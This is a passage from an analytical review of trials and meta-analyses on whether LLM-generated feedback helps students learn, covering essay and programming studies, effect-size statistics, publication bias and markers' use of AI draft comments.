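To find out whether comments taught students anything, researchers have to take the comments away and set another task. Many trials don't do this. *A Classroom Study of LLM-Generated Feedback Intervention in Introductory Programming* (2026) randomly varied the type of AI feedback within lab sessions and measured test results, the number of attempts and the time students took to write a correct program. The researchers acknowledge that these measures don't capture retention, understanding or transfer to new problems.

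The few trials that measure later work done without help have mostly found small benefits or none, as the Michigan trial of FeedbackWriter did with its quiz. Most had too few participants to distinguish a small benefit from none.

### A second essay on a new topic

In *Using LLMs to bring evidence-based feedback into the classroom*, Meyer, Jansen and colleagues (2024) found that students who received comments from GPT-3.5-turbo scored 0.19 standard deviations higher on their revised essays than students who were only told to revise. On a second essay about a new topic, the advantage was 0.13 standard deviations and was not statistically significant. The abstract reports the result for the revised essay but not for the new one.

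The obvious interpretation is that the comments repaired one essay and taught nothing that carried over to the next. The trial isn't precise enough to show that. Chen and colleagues give the p-value for the new essay as .259, which means that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about a quarter of the time. From the p-value and the effect it is possible to work out the standard error, which measures how far the estimate is likely to be from the truth:

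standard error ≈ 0.13 / 1.13 ≈ 0.115

A p-value of .259 corresponds to a *z* score of 1.13. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from about −0.10 to 0.36.

That range includes no effect of the comments on the new essay, a little harm, the same benefit as on the revision (0.19), and a slightly larger benefit. The two published effects differ by only 0.06, about half a standard error, so describing the effect as significant on the revision but not on the new essay exaggerates the contrast. If the true benefit on a new essay were 0.13, a trial with this precision would find a significant result only about one time in five.

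A benefit of 0.13 standard deviations would also be worth having, because it would move a student from the 50th to the 55th percentile after one round of comments from an already outdated model, at almost no cost. If the trial missed an effect of that size, that is a real but understandable failure. Its estimate is less precise than a simple trial with 459 students would give, and at that precision, finding the effect reliably would take about six times as many students.

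One would expect students to lose some of the benefit between the revision and the new essay, since a student can repair a draft without learning the general point, as the landlord question showed. The scoring may also have hidden a little of the benefit. Meyer and colleagues used a program that agreed well but not perfectly with expert scorers (a weighted kappa of 0.76), and random scoring errors spread the scores out, which makes any standardised effect look smaller.

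Students who received comments also reported more motivation for future writing tasks (*d* = 0.36) and more positive emotions (*d* = 0.34). If motivated students write more over the following months, they might improve in a way that one extra essay can't show, but nobody followed these students long enough to find out.

Yan (2024) gives a better reason to think that improvement in drafts can differ from progress on later work. Four groups of learners writing in a second language processed AI feedback in different ways, some alone and some with other people. Yan measured improvement from draft to final version on three tasks, and then performance on a new, similar task after the feedback had ended. Learners who worked through the feedback alone improved their drafts the most, but those who worked through it with a teacher made the most progress on the new task, so measuring only the drafts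 would have led to the wrong choice of method for improving later writing.

A longer trial, *When and How Does LLM-Generated Feedback Surpass Traditional Automated Writing Evaluation?*, followed 60 students of English who practised writing tasks from the IELTS exam for four weeks. The researchers randomly gave students comments from either ChatGPT or Pigai, an established automated essay-marking system. A research assistant passed the comments on so that students did not know the source. The two groups improved at about the same rate at first, but later the Pigai group levelled off while the ChatGPT group kept improving.

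Scores on a series of tasks are a better guide to learning than scores on one revision, provided they are for what students wrote before seeing comments on it. The trial can't show how much either tool taught, because it had no group that practised without feedback, and four weeks of practice would improve most people's exam essays. The researchers attribute part of ChatGPT's later advantage to increased motivation. That is plausible, but they did not randomise motivation, and improving may itself have made students more motivated.

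### Switching the hints off

Programming courses suit this kind of experiment because the software that checks students' code can switch AI feedback on for some tasks and off for others. Several trials concern one narrow kind of feedback, a language model's explanations of compiler error messages. A compiler translates a program into a form that the computer can execute, and rejects it if it breaks the rules of the programming language. Its error messages are terse and often baffle beginners.

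Pankiewicz and Baker (2025), whose trial Chen and colleagues summarise, studied 248 students in an introductory programming course at a European university. All of them got the ordinary compiler messages and test results. A randomly chosen group also got explanations of compiler errors from GPT-4o, and 81% of them called these explanations very or extremely useful. That group also reported more focus, and less confusion and frustration, after an error.

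The researchers switched off GPT-4o for the post-test, two months after the pre-test. Students who had earlier received its explanations finished in 27 minutes on average, compared with 33 for the others, and fixed errors faster. The estimated effect on their scores was slightly negative and well within what chance would produce (*p* = .427).

The gain in speed is evidence of learning, since the students no longer had any help. They may have become quicker at interpreting error messages, which saves time on every task. If so, the feedback taught a skill that the test score hardly measures, because the score depends mostly on whether the program does what the question asks. A student who can quickly spot a missing semicolon may still not know how to write the loop. The result is not a failure, but it doesn't show that the students had become better programmers in general.

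Zhou, Pankiewicz and colleagues (2025) used a stricter design in *Impact of LLM Feedback on Learner Persistence in Programming*. The 257 first-semester students had 141 tasks across 14 modules, usually one module a week. GPT-4 explained compiler errors to a randomly chosen group of 129 students during the first half of each module's tasks. In the second half, these students had only the standard messages, as the other 128 did throughout.

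Each hint had three parts. For a missing semicolon, GPT-4 explained the compiler's message and which line it referred to, told the student to add a semicolon at the end of that line, and reminded them that every statement in C#, the course language, must end with one. Zhou and colleagues describe this as guidance without explicit corrections, though for an error this simple, telling the student to add the semicolon is the correction.

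The table shows the difference between the groups in percentage points, with the margin of error. "Stuck" means that a student submitted at least seven attempts without solving the task, which researchers call wheel spinning.

| Measure | Tasks with hints | Tasks after the hints stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the last attempt | +2.9 (± 2.7) | +1.6 (± 3.7) |
| Tasks solved | +2.8 (± 2.9) | +1.6 (± 3.1) |
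| Tasks on which the student got stuck | −2.5 (± 2.4) | +1.9 (± 2.9) |
| Tasks with a break of two hours or more | −3.5 (± 3.5) | −1.2 (± 3.9) |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that almost all the benefits disappeared once the hints stopped. The figures for getting stuck support this, since the difference changed direction. The conclusion is less certain for scores and solved tasks, where the estimates fell by about half and the margins of error are so wide that the whole benefit could have survived, or none of it. Only one difference remained statistically significant without the hints. On challenging tasks, students who had previously had hints were less likely to take unusually long. But the researchers tested eight measures on two sets of tasks, and 16 tests would be expected to produce about one significant result by chance.

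The trial was also a hard test of the hints, for reasons Zhou and colleagues give. Fewer than 10% of submissions on the platform contain compiler errors, so most students saw few hints. Many students were complete beginners, who may have lacked the knowledge to generalise from an explanation of one error. The tasks were optional, so hints could have changed which tasks students attempted and how long they kept trying, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

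Another limitation is that the average over all 14 modules combines unaided tasks that students did after a handful of hints with tasks they did after 13 weeks of hints. If the hints taught something gradually, the unaided advantage should have grown over the semester, so comparing early and late modules would be useful.

An earlier trial in a similar course, cited by Zhou and colleagues, was more encouraging. Students who had lost their GPT hints solved later tasks faster than the comparison group. However, they were less likely to get the answer right at first and needed about seven submissions to catch up, which could mean that they had come to depend on the hints.

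*Navigating Compiler Errors with AI Assistance* (Pankiewicz and Baker, 2024) compares students with and without AI hints on individual compiler errors. For the error reporting that some path through the code does not return a value, the group with hints did slightly better on the first attempt and then fell behind while hints were available. Once it no longer had hints, that group improved distinctly. For a missing closing parenthesis, the group with hints did better while it had them and stayed ahead afterwards.

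The difference between the two errors makes sense. Students only have to notice a parenthesis error, so an explanation is enough to fix it. The message about missing return values concerns the program's logic, so the student has to think through every case. But these comparisons lose some of the protection of randomisation, because the figures for each error include only the students who made it. If the hints stopped the more careful students from repeating a mistake, the students left in the hint group's figures would be weaker on average, and the hints would look less effective than they were.

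Testing students after the help ends is older than language models. Marwan, Gao and colleagues (2020) ran a pilot with high school students new to programming, using software that gave adaptive feedback as they worked. They found evidence that the feedback may have improved students' performance on a later task done without it.

*It's Complicated* (Mihaylova, Norouzi and colleagues, 2026) points in the opposite direction. It analysed three rounds of a live web development course, each with a different model and feedback format, and found that students who had earlier received AI feedback in the same part of the course were less likely to solve the final project. The researchers did not randomise the feedback and say the comparison can't identify its effect. Students who are already struggling may get more feedback. Students' next submissions were also less correct after longer feedback, possibly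 because worse code gives the grader more to comment on.

### Tailored comments against one expert text

None of the trials so far tests whether personalising comments matters. Their comparison groups had no comments, standard messages or another system's feedback. Kinder and colleagues (2025), also summarised by Chen and colleagues, came closer. In their study, 269 trainee teachers in Germany read about a fictitious pupil and a fictitious teacher's recommendation, then wrote a paragraph on whether they agreed with it and why.

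GPT-4 commented on each paragraph written by one group. The other group all read the same expert text, which gave the correct decision and explained several ways to justify it. Everyone then wrote a paragraph judging a new case, without feedback. Two people scored the new paragraphs without knowing which feedback each writer had received, and their scores agreed closely (kappa = 0.88).

Trainees with tailored comments justified their decisions on the new case better than the others did, but they were no more likely to make the right decision. Kinder and colleagues report the size of the effect as Cohen's *f*², which compares the share of the variation that a factor explains with the share left unexplained:

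*f*² = *R*² / (1 − *R*²)

For two groups of equal size, *d* is about 2 × √*f*². The published *f*² of 0.017 therefore corresponds to a *d* of roughly 0.26. The *f*² for the length of the new paragraphs was 0.170, which corresponds to a *d* of roughly 0.8.

This is the best evidence so far that tailored AI comments can improve later work, and the comparison was demanding because the expert's text contained a full explanation. The result is harder to interpret because the trainees also wrote more, which gave them more chances to include a good reason. They might have learned to justify decisions more thoroughly, which is a worthwhile skill for a teacher, or they might have come to believe that longer answers are better. Their decisions suggest that they had not become better at judging the case.

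The two groups' feedback also differed in source, since one came from GPT-4 and the other from a person, and may have differed in style and tone. To isolate the effect of tailoring, researchers could give some students comments that GPT-4 had written about another student's answer, which would keep source, style and tone the same. Kinder and colleagues found that trainees spent more time per word on the tailored feedback and rated it more useful and interesting, so part of the benefit may come from reading more attentively when a text is visibly about one's own work.

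### Teacher, classmate or AI, with the source hidden

Knowing that a comment came from a machine may change how a student reads it and what she learns from it. Weidlich and colleagues removed this problem in *Teacher, Peer, or AI?*, a trial with 90 students in a lecture course on education at the University of Zurich. The students wrote about a fictitious school evaluation and received feedback a week later from a teacher, a classmate or a custom version of GPT-4 that had the lecture slides, readings and rubric. All feedback followed the same template of ratings on nine criteria, short comments and a closing paragraph. Because writing feedback is itself instructive, students in all three groups commented on a classmate's work before receiving their own feedback.

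The trial measured the revised assignment, so it belongs with the revision experiments. But its more detailed results show that students may gain little from AI comments even on the assignment they are revising.

| Quality of the revised work | Average before | Teacher | Classmate | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific argument (out of 4) | 2.56 | 3.04 | no significant difference from the others | 2.59 |
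| Formal quality (out of 6) | 4.16 | 4.64 | 4.65 | 4.17 |

The scores after revision are adjusted to show how a student with an average first version would have done. With GPT-4's comments, such a student's argument and formal quality hardly changed. Content quality, the third dimension, did not differ significantly between sources of feedback.

Weidlich and colleagues put the teachers' advantage over GPT-4 at *d* = 0.82 for argument and 0.63 for formal quality. As in the Michigan trial, these figures divide the difference by the standard deviation that remains after adjusting for first drafts. Dividing by the ordinary standard deviation of revised scores gives about 0.43 and 0.37. These are still sizeable, but each group had only about 30 students, so the true differences could be much smaller or larger. The teachers had about half an hour per assignment, which few courses can provide.

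Weidlich and colleagues studied how students revised the first of two graded assignments in a course. Scoring the second assignment as well would have let them measure later work with no extra teaching. They acknowledge that their focus on short-term revision leaves transfer and long-term effects untested.

### Hints before answers

Most advice on feedback, including the rubric by Chen and colleagues, favours comments that let the student find the answer. In *Assessing the Impact and Underlying Pathways of Sequenced AI feedback*, Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this advice with GPT-5, the newest model in any of these trials. They recruited American college students through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and analysed the results of 199. The topic was the multimedia principle, the idea that people learn better from words and pictures than from words alone.

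The learners worked through 13 practice tasks, eight multiple-choice and five open-ended. One randomly chosen group got sequenced feedback. After a first wrong answer, GPT-5 gave them encouragement, praise for what was good, and hints that didn't reveal the solution. If they were still wrong, it gave the correct answer and an explanation. The other group got the correct answer and explanation straight away. Both groups took the same 20-point test before and after the practice.

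The sequenced group did worse, averaging 10.40 points compared with 11.24 for the other group after adjustment for scores on the first test. The difference of roughly 0.3 standard deviations was statistically significant (*p* = .02). As in other cases, learners preferred the feedback that helped them less. The sequenced group found its feedback more encouraging (*d* = 0.55) and felt more independent (*d* = 0.45), though it also reported more mental effort.

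Cao and colleagues suggest that sequenced feedback encouraged trial and error. Learners who received it made three or more submissions on an average of 2.1 tasks, compared with 1.5 in the other group, and learners who did this more often scored lower on the test. Learners who find the material hard will need more attempts and also score lower, so the association doesn't show that resubmitting caused the low scores.

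A simpler explanation is that the sequenced group saw fewer explanations. Its learners got only praise and advice when they answered correctly the first time, while learners in the other group also got an explanation of why the answer was right. Learners in the sequenced group who gave up after the hints never saw the correct answer. Both groups practised for about the same time (31 and 29 minutes), so the hints took up time that the other group could spend on explanations.

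The test may also have favoured direct answers. It followed practice immediately and repeated the pre-test questions, so it mostly measured what people could recall or recognise from half an hour of study. In the Phye and Sanders experiment that Shute reviewed, being given correct answers helped on a retention test but made no significant difference on transfer. Cao and colleagues recommend a delayed test and more demanding tasks. GPT-4o scored the open-ended answers, which were worth 6 of the 20 points. This is a minor concern because its scores correlated closely with human scores in a sample (0.86 and 0.94).

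Asher and colleagues' experiment on fencing problems seems to contradict this result, because the group whose AI tutor withheld the answer did better than the group that read explanations. But learners spent nearly twice as long with that tutor and got more practice. Together, the two trials suggest that withholding an answer helps only if the student uses the extra time to think, and that a hint followed by a quick second guess teaches less than a good explanation. Checking this would require a trial that holds time constant and includes a later test on new problems.

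Because both groups had GPT-5 feedback, the trial also can't show how much either kind taught compared with no feedback.

### A national exam

The most convincing outcome in this literature comes from a trial of Letrus, a Brazilian platform that uses AI to mark and comment on essays and predates comments written by modern language models. Ferman, Lima and Riva studied it in public high schools in the state of Espírito Santo. Their outcome was the essay score on Brazil's national college admissions exam. Students write this essay without the platform, and markers with no connection to the trial score it. Students cared about the result, and nobody had designed the exam to suit the software.

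J-PAL, a research network that promotes randomised evaluations of social programmes, reports that students in schools with the platform wrote more practice essays and scored higher on the national exam. Public school students in the state closed 9% of the gap with private school students. The platform flagged grammatical mistakes and sped up routine corrections, and teachers spent more time discussing essays with students one to one.

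It is unclear which part of this package helped. Students using Letrus wrote more essays, got a grade and comments soon after writing, and had more of their teachers' attention. Any of these could improve an exam essay, and practice alone might well do so. Isolating the effect of the comments would require schools where students wrote as many essays and talked to their teachers as much, but received no automated comments. The trial did not include such schools because it was designed to test whether the whole programme worked.

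The trial also tested a second version of the programme, in which trained graders reviewed the AI feedback. This review did not improve students' results any further. J-PAL infers that teachers could understand and use the feedback on their own, but that human review may still be worth paying for where teachers are less able to judge the AI's feedback. The result is a reason to doubt that better comments always lead to better exam results, although it comes from one system whose feedback was largely about routine matters.

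J-PAL also notes that Espírito Santo rose from 11th to 1st in the national writing rankings after adopting the platform statewide. This is much weaker evidence than the trial, because rankings also depend on results in other states, and a state that buys a writing platform may be doing other things to improve its schools.

The platform has since expanded to more than a million students. A follow-up trial in the state of Ceará would have tracked 100,000 students into university and work between 2024 and 2026, much further than any other study of automated feedback described here. The US Agency for International Development funded the trial, which ended when the agency closed in 2025.

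### The trials side by side

The effects in the table can't be ranked because the comparison groups differ. The delays are also short. The two months in Pankiewicz and Baker's study are the time between the pre-test and the post-test. Students received explanations in between, so the interval doesn't show how long any learning lasted.

| Trial | Source of feedback | Comparison group | When students did the measured work | Outcome | Result |
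|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meyer and colleagues | GPT-3.5-turbo | Instruction to revise | Next task, after the revision | New essay, scored by a program | *d* = 0.13, not significant |
| Pankiewicz and Baker (2025) | GPT-4o | Standard error messages | Two months after the pre-test, with explanations off | Programming post-test | Six minutes faster, no higher scores |
| Zhou and colleagues | GPT-4 | Standard error messages | Second half of each module | New programming tasks, checked by software | Almost no significant benefits without the hints |
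| Kinder and colleagues | GPT-4 | One expert text for everyone | Next task | New case, scored by two people who did not know the group | Better justifications (*d* of roughly 0.26), no better decisions |
| *Teacher, Peer, or AI?* | GPT-4 | Teacher or classmate | Revision only | Same assignment, scored by people | Teachers ahead of GPT-4 on argument and formal quality |
| *When and How Does LLM-Generated Feedback Surpass Traditional Automated Writing Evaluation?* | ChatGPT | Pigai | Over four weeks | Scores on a series of IELTS tasks | ChatGPT group ahead in the later weeks |
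| Cao and colleagues | GPT-5, hints before answers | GPT-5, answers straight away | Same session | Same test as before practice | Hints first did worse, by roughly 0.3 standard deviations |
| Letrus trial | Letrus, an older AI system, as part of a package | Schools without the platform | National exam | Essay on the admissions exam | Higher scores, with 9% of the gap to private schools closed |

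## What the pooled results show

Most trials are small, so researchers combine their results in a meta-analysis. Ten trials of 100 students can together detect an effect that each would miss alone, provided they all tested much the same thing.

### How pooling works

Researchers search databases for studies that meet set criteria and convert each result into an effect size, usually Hedges' *g*, which is *d* with a correction for small samples. They then average the effect sizes, giving more weight to more precise studies:

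pooled effect = Σ(*w* × *g*) / Σ*w*, where *w* = 1 / (*s*² + *τ*²)

Here *s* is a study's standard error, and *τ* (tau) is the standard deviation of the true effects across studies. Researchers call this real variation heterogeneity.

Suppose a large trial finds an effect of 0.10 with a standard error of 0.10, and a small trial finds 0.50 with a standard error of 0.20. If *τ*, the standard deviation of true effects across studies, is zero, their weights are 100 and 25, and the pooled effect is 0.18. If *τ* is 0.20, the weights are 20 and 12.5, and the pooled effect is 0.25. Small trials therefore get relatively more weight when effects vary. This is a problem because small trials are the most likely to be published only if their results look good.

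Most reviews report heterogeneity as *I*², the percentage of the variation between results that chance does not explain. This doesn't show how far apart the effects are. A prediction interval does, because it gives the range in which the true effect in a new study would probably fall:

prediction interval ≈ pooled effect ± 2 × √(*τ*² + SE²)

SE is the standard error of the pooled effect. Adding studies narrows the confidence interval around the average, but the prediction interval stays at least about four *τ* wide. The prediction interval is more relevant to a school choosing one AI grader for one course.

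### One set of comments, three averages

Suppose practising a skill raises students' test scores by 0.50 standard deviations, an AI grader's comments on the practice add another 0.30, and a teacher's comments would add 0.40. Three reviewers each pool eight equally sized trials of this grader, but the trials have different comparison groups.

| What the comparison group did | Advantage of the AI group | Trials in review A | Trials in review B | Trials in review C |
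|---|---|---|---|---|
| No practice | 0.80 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Practice without comments | 0.30 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| Practice with a teacher's comments | −0.10 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Pooled effect | | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.00 |

The grader's comments are equally good in all three reviews, and the arithmetic is correct in each. Even so, review A would probably conclude that the grader has a substantial effect on learning, and review C that it makes no difference. A careful reader could tell from the heterogeneity that something was wrong with the averages, but would need a list of the comparison groups to see why.

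### AI feedback against human feedback

*How does artificial intelligence compare to human feedback?* (Kaliisa, Misiejuk and colleagues, 2025) avoided the worst of this problem by including only studies that compared AI feedback with feedback from a teacher or a classmate. It covers 41 articles with 4,813 students in total. A positive effect means the students with AI feedback did better.

| Outcome | Pooled effect (*g*) | 95% confidence interval | Prediction interval |
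|---|---|---|---|
| Performance after the feedback | 0.25 | −0.11 to 0.60 | −0.87 to 1.37 |
| Gain from before to after | 0.36 | −0.37 to 1.10 | −2.21 to 2.93 |
| Students' opinion of the feedback | −0.20 | −0.67 to 0.27 | −1.56 to 1.16 |

The 0.25 figure comes from only 11 of the articles, although the abstract gives it right after the total of 41 studies. The performance measure covers knowledge and how well students did a task, so it doesn't separate learning from producing a better piece of work.

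The prediction interval implies that *τ* is about 0.5. If the true effects follow a bell curve, AI feedback would do worse than human feedback in roughly three settings out of ten, even though the average favours AI. Such a wide interval means that future studies could find a large difference in either direction. Kaliisa and colleagues recognise this later in the paper, but at one point they wrongly conclude that wide intervals make a meaningful difference in future studies unlikely.

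#### What "no significant difference" means

None of the three pooled effects is statistically significant, but this does not show that AI feedback is as good as human feedback, because the data may also be compatible with large differences. Showing equivalence, as Grion and colleagues tried to do in Padua, requires the whole confidence interval to lie within the range of differences too small to matter.

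If differences of up to 0.2 don't matter, the interval from −0.11 to 0.60 does not show equivalence, because it extends too far in favour of AI. Its lower end does suggest that AI feedback is not much worse than human feedback on average. This result is useful but fragile. When Kaliisa and colleagues adjusted for studies that might be missing, the effect fell to 0.09, with an interval from −0.31 to 0.48. When they instead removed two outlying studies, the effect was 0.19 and just reached statistical significance. They warn readers not to treat the lack of significance as equivalence, yet they also call the result evidence that AI is "no less effective than human feedback".

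#### Which AI, and which humans

The review also covers mostly old technology, because Kaliisa and colleagues searched for studies in January 2024. Twenty of the 41 articles tested rule-based programs such as Grammarly and Pigai, six tested other machine learning systems, and only five tested generative AI such as ChatGPT. Most of the rest did not give enough detail to classify. Thirty-three of the articles were about language and writing, and none were about programming. The 0.25 therefore comes largely from comparing people with grammar checkers, and it is weak evidence about an AI grader built on a recent model.

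The results also vary with who gave the human feedback. In the studies of gains, AI feedback did worse than classmates' feedback (−0.82) and better than teachers' (0.72). Kaliisa and colleagues use positive numbers to favour AI, so this contrast favours classmates over teachers, although they interpret it the other way round. It doesn't show that classmates give better feedback than teachers, because the two figures come from different studies and both have wide margins of error that include zero.

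Some of the published margins of error are implausibly small. For one study of students' apprehension about writing, the effect is 0.43 with an interval from 0.41 to 0.45. An ordinary two-group comparison would need tens of thousands of students to be that precise, many times more than all 41 articles had together. This effect is listed separately with the motivational outcomes and was not used to calculate the pooled 0.25. But if similar errors affected the pooled studies, some would have too much weight and *I*² would be too high.

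Kaliisa and colleagues did not pool the comparisons involving a mix of human and AI feedback, which are the closest their review comes to AI-mediated feedback. Eleven studies compared a teacher alone with a teacher plus AI. Six found that adding AI had a significant benefit on some outcome, and one found significant harm. The effects on writing ranged from −0.84 to 1.96, so an average would not have meant much.

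### Reviews of automated writing feedback

Older reviews of automated feedback report larger effects because most of them measure whether the software helps, not whether it helps more than a person does. Among those that Kaliisa and colleagues summarise, Fleckenstein and colleagues (2023) pooled 20 studies of automated feedback on writing and found an effect of 0.55, and Zhai and Ma (2023) pooled 26 studies of automated writing evaluation and found 0.86. Subtracting Kaliisa and colleagues' 0.25 from either figure would not show how much human feedback helps, because the studies, tools and comparison groups all differ.

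The oldest pooled result is also the most relevant to learning. Azevedo and Bernard (1995) reviewed feedback in computer-based lessons and found an average effect of 0.80 in 22 studies with an immediate test, but 0.35 in nine studies with a delayed one. The two averages come from different studies, so the delay may not explain the whole difference. Still, a review that pools mostly immediate tests will probably overstate how much students retain.

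### Why the figures for generative AI are larger

Several recent meta-analyses report effects of about 0.6 to 1.2 standard deviations for generative AI in education. *Transforming Learning or Empty Promise?* reports the largest, an effect of 1.19 on academic achievement across 52 studies. Taken literally, the average student with AI would outscore about 88% of the students without it. An effect of 1.19 is also more than twice the average effect of feedback in Wisniewski and colleagues' review.

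The other reviews differ in what they combine. *Are We Overestimating the Power of Generative AI?* reports an average effect of 0.69 from 56 studies, but that average mixes academic performance with outcomes such as anxiety, motivation and creativity. *Effects of GenAI interventions on student academic performance* reports 0.68 from 19 studies, two of which had no control group and only compared students before and after. *Evaluating the effects of Generative AI on student learning outcomes* reports 0.57, measured against either older AI tools or no intervention.

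None of these figures estimates how much students learn from comments on their work. The reviews pool many uses of AI, and a chatbot that explains a topic or helps write an essay may have quite different effects from a grader that comments on a finished answer. Some students also still had the AI when researchers measured their performance, which can make a tool look effective even if they learned less. *Artificial Intelligence in K–12 Schools* (Barnard, Fesler and Loeb) describes a trial of mathematics practice in which students with a general chatbot did better than students without AI during practice but worse on a later closed-book exam.

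*Transforming Learning or Empty Promise?* reports that generative AI worked best for formative purposes, which it lists as assessment, feedback and tutoring. This is the closest any of the four comes to the question, but it groups feedback with tutoring, which often gives students much more practice and attention. The combined result therefore can't show that the comments alone had any effect.

### Publication bias, corrections and a retraction

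Publication bias arises when studies with positive results are more likely to be published. Suppose the true effect of some AI tool is 0.10, and many teams each test it on two groups of 50 students. Some will find much larger effects by chance. If journals accept only significant benefits, every published effect will be at least 0.39, and the average will be about 0.48. A meta-analysis of those papers would give a precise estimate nearly five times the true effect.

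Researchers look for publication bias by checking whether small studies report larger effects than big ones, as they would if small studies with disappointing results were missing. Kaliisa and colleagues found no significant sign of it, but the usual tests can easily miss it with only 12 comparisons.

The problem looks much worse in research on AI in education as a whole. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning*, a meta-analysis of meta-analyses covering 1,840 effect sizes from 67 reviews, found strong evidence of severe publication bias and extreme heterogeneity. NEPC, an education policy centre at the University of Colorado, quotes the paper's conclusion that a positive effect of AI is plausible but the evidence does not justify concrete recommendations for teaching or policy.

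The Hechinger Report's *An audit finds serious flaws in research on AI in education* (2026) describes an audit by Patrick O'Neill, a community college professor in Indiana. He examined 14 of 39 meta-analyses that had all reported substantial benefits, and found impossible statistics, references that did not exist and conclusions that went beyond the data. One underlying study compared nursing students who had three hours a week of AI-supported teaching with students who had no sessions, as in the first row of the worked example. O'Neill also found that two-thirds of the calls for papers on AI in education were specifically for research on its benefits.

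O'Neill is now pooling 44 experiments that he considers well designed. In his preliminary calculations, the effects range from very helpful to very harmful and average roughly zero. Like the large positive averages, this one combines different uses of AI, so it is no better as evidence about feedback.

Critics have also challenged individual reviews. Deng and colleagues (2025) pooled 69 studies and concluded that ChatGPT improves academic performance. According to Briefly's *How AI Impacts Academic Thinking, Writing and Learning*, Weidlich and colleagues objected that the review treated writing feedback, memorising medical terms and unrestricted help with essays as equivalent. Pedro (2026), in *Why This AI Meta-Analysis Tells Us Less Than It Seems*, makes a similar complaint about a newer review with an average effect of 0.80. He considers its methods sound, but thinks the review can't be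 better than the small, short studies it includes.

Wang and Fan (2025), a widely read review, pooled 51 studies of ChatGPT and reported an effect of 0.867 on learning performance. The preprint *Substantial Errors Invalidate the Conclusion from Wang and Fan (2025)* reports numerous errors in how Wang and Fan extracted data from the studies. The journal retracted the review in April 2026. According to the *Retraction Note*, discrepancies in the analysis had undermined the editor's confidence in the article, and Wang and Fan did not reply to the journal's messages about the retraction.

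### Counting only the strong studies

*The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, a March 2026 Stanford report from the AI Hub for Education, describes the studies that meet a high standard without averaging their results. Among more than 800 papers relevant to primary and secondary schools, it found only 20 strong causal studies. A November update by Walker, Fesler and colleagues raised the count to 52, out of 1,686 papers.

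These proportions are low partly because the collection includes descriptive studies and reviews that never tried to measure an effect. Of the 868 papers that Walker and colleagues considered for the update, 201 were randomised trials or quasi-experiments (comparisons without random assignment), and 32 of those, about one in six, met the standard.

Judging by the update's short descriptions, only about ten of the 52 studies are mainly about feedback on students' work. Seven of those ten measured something students did later, so they are the most useful evidence on learning.

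Three of the seven studies compared students who had AI feedback with students who had none. The Letrus programme in Brazil raised exam scores, but AI feedback was only one part of it. In Meyer and colleagues' 2024 trial, AI feedback had no significant benefit when students wrote a new essay. In a semester-long trial with 155 students of discrete mathematics, AI feedback on proofs and an AI chatbot improved homework but had no significant effect on exams taken without them.

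Another three studies involved human feedback. In Michigan, AI suggestions to TAs improved students' revisions but not their quiz scores. In a newer trial by Meyer's team, 391 German students received comments from either teachers or GPT-4 on their English essays, and the two groups did not differ significantly in their revisions or later writing. Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave 197 American college students feedback from GPT-5 or a human educator, and the two groups' learning gains were statistically equivalent. The seventh study, by Cao and colleagues, compared two kinds of GPT-5 feedback.

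Walker and colleagues write that students with AI feedback can do as well as or better than students with educators' feedback. It is reasonable to say they can do as well, although only Zhao's trial showed equivalence. Neither of the two trials that directly compared AI comments with an educator's found better learning with AI, though students in both preferred some qualities of the AI comments.

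The count of ten is probably too low. Walker and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed relevant work, because they draw mainly on preprints and a language model did most of the first screening. Their list omits Kinder and colleagues' trial with trainee teachers and Zhou and colleagues' trial of compiler hints. Adding them would not change the overall impression much, since one is mildly encouraging and the other is not.

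## What markers and students do with AI feedback in real courses

In most of the trials described so far, the researchers made sure that students received comments and had time to read them. In an ordinary course, the marker may ignore the model's draft or pass it on unchecked, and the student may never act on the feedback.

### Drafts that markers can ignore

Many courses do not require markers to write comments. In an undergraduate machine learning course at Princeton University, TAs had to score every answer but rarely explained the score. Mahinpei, Dean and colleagues (*AI Assistance for Discretionary Work*, 2026) tested whether draft comments from OpenAI's o4-mini would lead the TAs to explain scores more often.

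The experiment ran through the autumn of 2025 with all 11 of the course's TAs and 88 students. After scoring an answer, the TA clicked a button. For a randomly chosen half of the answers to each question, the TA then saw a draft comment that o4-mini had written from the question, the instructor's solution, the rubric and the student's answer. The TA could send the draft, edit it or ignore it. For the other half no draft appeared, but the TA could still write a comment.

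Across 2,828 answers, the drafts raised the share that received a comment by 10.8 percentage points, from roughly 22% to 32%. TAs spent about as long per character with a draft as without one, and they wrote more, so the drafts probably added to their total work. The time records cover only answers that received a comment, so they leave out the time TAs spent reading drafts they then rejected. When a draft was available, TAs used it in 54% of the comments they wrote, so only about one draft in six reached a student in any form. In Michigan, AI suggestions also led TAs to write longer comments in about the same time.

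In interviews, TAs said they often knew what was wrong with an answer but struggled to put it into words, and a draft gave them a start. Several said drafts had caught mistakes they had missed. After reading the draft, TAs said they would have lowered the grade for 3.9% of the answers. That would be an improvement if the drafts were right, but the trial did not measure whether they were.

The TAs used drafts in 60% of their comments on the first homework and 78% on the second, but only 34% on the fourth. They also commented less as the term went on, with or without drafts, and some blamed their growing workload. Mahinpei and colleagues conclude that drafts help markers get started, but that markers may need incentives or a lighter workload to keep going.

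Students rated the comments about equally useful in both conditions (3.48 and 3.47 out of 5). The trial did not measure learning, which would have been hard because every student had answers in both conditions. But the course has two exams, so the researchers could have matched exam questions to homework questions and checked whether students did better on topics where their homework answer had come with a draft. The effect would probably be small, because only about one answer in ten received a comment it would not otherwise have had.

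### When the AI's judgement comes first

The Princeton instructors insisted that TAs score each answer before seeing the draft, because they worried that TAs would otherwise rely on it. Jisc, a non-profit that supports UK universities and colleges with digital technology, encountered the same worry in a year-long pilot that began in 2025. Staff tried specialised marking tools (Graide, Keath and TeacherMatic) and general assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot. Jisc let the institutions set most of the rules but required human oversight wherever AI marked or commented on students' work.

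Jisc's *The Practicalities of Keeping the Human in the Loop* (2026) describes how hard it was to keep markers in the loop during a pilot. One difficulty was "unintentional steering", where the AI's assessment looks so complete that it shapes the marker's own. Another is that a marker may skim the work and the AI's feedback and click "next". Jisc does not blame laziness, since the institutions joined the pilot to reduce their workload and a marker who checks everything properly saves little time.

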